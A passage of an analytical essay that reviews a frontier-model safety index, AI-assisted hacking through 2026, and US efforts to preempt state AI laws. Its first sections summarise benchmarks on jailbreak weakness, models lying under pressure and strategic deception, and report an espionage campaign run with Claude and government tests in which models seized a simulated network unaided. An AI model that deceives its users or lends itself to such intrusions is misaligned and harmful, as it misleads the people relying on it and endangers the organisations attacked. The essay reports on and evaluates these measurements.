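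The order was different for safety. Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index score, 33.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

### What the Risk Index can show

The Risk Index is the plain average of six tests. The table lists them with invented scores for two imaginary models, A and B.

| Test | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Help with biology questions that could serve good or harmful ends | 90 | 10 |
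| Agent Red Teaming | Weakness against jailbreaks | 60 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions | 15 | 75 |
| MASK | Deliberately false answers under pressure | 20 | 55 |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text scenarios | 10 | 30 |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentional harm in text adventure games | 15 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **35** | **35** |

Both models score 35, but that doesn't make them equally safe for the same job. Model A answers most of the hazardous biology questions and is easy to jailbreak, so it would be the worse choice for anonymous users. Model B refuses dangerous requests but often gives wrong answers confidently and lies under pressure, so a hospital or law firm would have more reason to avoid it.

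Equal weights also let a developer offset a 30-point rise in help with hazardous biology by cutting overconfidence by 30 points. Few people would accept that trade, because an overconfident answer usually does limited damage and a pathogen could kill millions. A third of the index comes from behavior in text games and fictional scenarios. A model that lies or steals there may have a real disposition to do so, or it may just be playing the game, and the score does not separate the two. Since the tests measure different things, ten points on one are not clearly equivalent to ten on another. The tests on which models differ most will have the most influence on the ranking.

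An average is still worth publishing because it is easy to follow and gives companies something to compete on besides capability. A model that does badly on all six tests will also get a bad average however the tests are weighted. MASK and Machiavelli both concern deception, so their scores could reasonably be combined. Overconfidence is more of an accuracy problem, and help with hazardous biology depends on what a model lets other people do. Separate scores are more useful for those two, and for biology a fixed limit would make more sense than a trade-off against other scores.

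The index can therefore support the claim that Opus 4.5 did better on average than its rivals on these six tests. The newsletter's phrase "safest frontier model" is a broader claim. None of the six tests measures how much a model could help a hacker or how well its developer watches for misuse.

This is one reason why the company that had just disclosed the espionage campaign could get the top safety ranking. Another is that the hackers used Claude two months before Opus 4.5 came out, so CAIS was testing a newer model. A model that resists jailbreaks better than its rivals can still fail against a well-funded group that keeps trying, and Anthropic itself reported that Opus 4.5 had weaknesses of this kind. Attackers also look for the most useful tool, which may well be a relatively safe one. The public knows about the campaign because Anthropic looked for misuse and published what it found,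 so a company that looked less hard would have had a cleaner public record.

### AI and hacking since then

By December 2026, neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.5 was close to the strongest public models, which were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic was also reporting misuse on a larger scale. Its espionage report had covered one group. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a German catalogue of malware and research on it, links to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report and tags that report with 37 group labels. The labels do not show how many of the 37 were hackers, and better detection may account for part of the increase.

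In November 2025 Anthropic defended releasing models that attackers could misuse, on the grounds that defenders need the same abilities. But in April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organizations, for securing their own software, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. That same month Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

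In September 2025, a state-sponsored group with a purpose-built system still had to check Claude's work and approve its main steps, which limited the campaign, and most of its intrusions failed. The need for human approval has since disappeared in at least some tests. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The conditions favored the models. Their safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security staff might have noticed and stopped them.

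## The push to preempt state AI laws

In November 2025, the White House and House Republican leaders were trying to stop states from regulating AI. The effort most threatened two state measures on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. The administration's favorite example of state regulation was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems.

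### Who can override a state law

Valid federal law prevails over state law, so Congress can displace a state's AI rules by passing a statute. A federal agency can do the same by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it, expressly or by implication. A president cannot displace state law alone. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) explains that an executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, who have only the powers the law already gives them.

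Supporters of preemption therefore tried Congress first. In the first half of 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill, which needed only 50 votes in the Senate. They later cut it to five years and narrowed it so that it would have applied only to states that accepted money from a new $500 million broadband fund. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

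### The leaked draft order

The second attempt used both an executive order and a defense bill. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the full draft of the order, dated November 19, 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had a role in most of the agency work it called for, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025). The order's force would vary by agency, but Axios judged that it would have much less force than legislation.

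The Justice Department was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft suggested two legal arguments it could use. The first was based on the "dormant" commerce clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct that trade even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made nearly the same argument in September.

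Bullock considers the argument meritless against the laws the draft targeted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, and even supporters of the argument usually admit that the AI laws do not. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court ruled against Arizona's requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law whose burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. But the justices noted that the Arizona rule was not a safety law, and a judge who used *Pike* to strike down the RAISE Act would have to overrule New York's legislature on whether the act makes people safer.

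The second argument was that existing federal regulations already preempt some state laws, but there were few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with. Bullock adds that AI companies could have brought such a case themselves, but none had yet challenged the best-known state laws.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would list objectionable state laws and withhold money from the states on the list. The money would come from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband access. About half of it, more than $21 billion, was expected to be left over for uses other than building networks. Bullock thought this part of the draft had the most potential to change what states do, although its legality was doubtful. Nothing in the BEAD statute clearly allows the department to withhold money over AI policy. Earlier that month, a federal court in Rhode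 Island had ruled against the Transportation Department for similarly making grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement.

States could win such a case and still wait years for the money. California and New York can afford to wait, but a small rural state may not be able to, so the threat was strongest against states that had not passed the laws the White House most disliked. The draft also told all agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which total more than $250 billion a year for state and local governments.

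**The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, presumably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This was the weakest of the four instruments. The FCC can preempt some state regulation of telecommunications and information services, but existing case law classifies AI systems as neither. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

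The **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** was to issue a policy statement on state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC would argue that altered outputs deceive consumers and that federal law already forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC has power over deceptive practices, but a policy statement generally cannot preempt state laws by itself. It can only give companies and government lawyers an argument to use in court. Bullock knew of no earlier use of this particular argument.

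In AISN 66, the Center for AI Safety mixed up the roles of the FCC and the FTC. It wrote that the FCC would examine laws on truthful outputs and the FTC would write nationwide rules. In the copy of the draft order posted on LessWrong as *Rumored Trump EO*, the FTC handles truthful outputs and only has to publish a policy statement. The Center also wrote that the order would "empower" agencies to preempt state laws, which an executive order cannot do. It corrected both points in AISN 67, but the headline still read "Executive Order Blocks State AI Laws".

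### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, attracts unrelated proposals because Congress treats it as must-pass. Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round* gives a day-by-day account of the attempt to add preemption to it. On Monday, November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he was considering the addition. President Trump endorsed the idea on Tuesday. The draft order leaked on Wednesday, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately used it to pressure Congress. On Thursday, House Republican leaders reportedly asked the White House to hold the order back to allow time to negotiate. By Friday the White House had paused it, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *White House Pauses Draft Order Aimed at Challenging State AI Regulations* (2025). AISN 66, published eleven days later,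 did not mention the pause.

Preemption was harder to pass than in the summer. The NDAA needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats, and Democrats such as Brian Schatz opposed including preemption. So did Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, which was responsible for the bill.

A poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that 57% of voters opposed putting preemption in the NDAA, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Some opponents may have objected only to using the NDAA to pass preemption, rather than to preemption itself. Even so, support was low enough that few members of Congress would have feared voting no. More than 200 lawmakers cited voters' concerns in a letter asking congressional leaders to drop the provision.

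### The arguments

Trump made an economic case for preemption. He posted that AI investment was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that state overregulation threatened it (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The drafters of the order added that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with and that the United States is in a race with its adversaries. Their best argument was that one state's legislature can in effect make policy for people who cannot vote it out, because a developer sells the same model in every state and may build it to satisfy the strictest state's rules. National markets are a standard reason for national rules, and some Democrats agreed. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported broad preemption partly to get rid of the AI law he had signed.

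The industry's numbers are less persuasive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These counts don't show that the laws conflict, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act have similar requirements. CCIA also estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

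Opponents answered that there were no national rules to replace the state ones. The wording of the NDAA provision was unclear and the draft order described the federal framework only in general terms, so the immediate effect would have been to remove state rules without replacing them. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies said in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that the Justice Department normally enforces a standard that Congress has passed, but with the task force it would be "using litigation to create one".

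States' rights divided the Republicans. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the House plan. Politicians in both parties also invoked child protection. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, accused the industry of wanting unbridled AI "at the expense of our kids' brains", and Trump promised that his federal standard would protect children.

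The case for preempting state AI laws depends largely on whether preemption comes with federal requirements for developers. In November 2025 it did not, and the opponents had the better argument. Their objection is weaker against the kind of bill Congress began to discuss in 2026, which sets its own requirements.

### What Trump signed

Congressional leaders left preemption out of the NDAA in early December. AISN 66 had relayed Axios's view that the effort was a long shot. The defeat removed the reason for holding back the executive order, which Trump signed on December 11. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called the defeat the administration's second major one of the year in Congress on AI.

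The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), follows the draft closely but has a milder title and several other changes.

| Clause | November draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attacks California's and Colorado's laws and a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Attacks only Colorado's law; promises to work with Congress |
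| Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws | Challenge those inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Commerce's list | Laws that conflict with federal policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with it; may also name helpful ones |
| Broadband money | Withhold from listed states | Same |
| Other grants | States agree not to enforce their laws in any year they receive money | States agree for the grant's performance period |
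| FCC | Consider a disclosure standard | Same |
| FTC | Policy statement on truthful outputs | Same |
| Proposed statute | Preempt conflicting state laws | Same, but spare child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI |

The exceptions in the last row addressed some critics' objections, but they apply only to the statute the White House would propose to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. Removing California from the opening section also had no legal effect, since the task force could still challenge SB 53.

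### The order in practice

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. No lawsuit followed in its first weeks, but the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later sued over Colorado's AI Act. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

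That was the administration's clearest success, but the lawsuits may have had little to do with it, since Colorado's governor had wanted to get rid of the old law for some time. The rewrite also left the commerce clause argument untested, and by the end of November 2026 neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish its list of onerous state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts running only when that list is published. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year lists the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main attempts to override state laws, and does not include an FCC standard among them.

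The FTC's statement was also due by March 11. The commission released a proposal for public comment on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado's law was an odd target because, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the state had already repealed it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

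The proposal could still matter to companies. The FTC warned that a business that alters or steers its model's outputs to comply with such a state law risks federal enforcement for deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. That risk would give a company a strong reason to challenge the state law in court, even if the FTC never sued anyone.

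Six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, published in December 2025, raised the possibility that Hochul would veto the RAISE Act. She signed it days later, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that weakened it.

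### Congress tries again

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had already proposed a single national framework in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes the bill as a way to write the administration's deregulatory approach into law.

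In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, also required audits of leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

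Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for minors. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the bill was aimed at the state laws that matter most for frontier models.

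State officials were open to federal regulation. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Money and the midterms

Both sides of the dispute also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. Public First, which former representatives Chris Stewart and Brad Carson announced in November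 2025, favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

Their largest fight was over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

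In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress.

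The results are weak evidence about preemption itself. Republicans backed by Public First mostly lost as well, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but a person can oppose a nearby data center without having a view on who should regulate AI models.

The change of majority mattered more than the spending. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. She has not released the full text. CCIA's members would gain little from that version, because it would raise the weakest rules but leave the strictest state's rules in force. It would also be hard to apply. If federal law required incident reports within three days and yearly audits, and a state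 required reports within one day but no audits, somebody would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law preempting state AI regulation, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both remain law. A new statute would have to pass the Democratic Congress that takes office in January. It would also need the signature of a president who wants a federal standard that states cannot exceed, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto.
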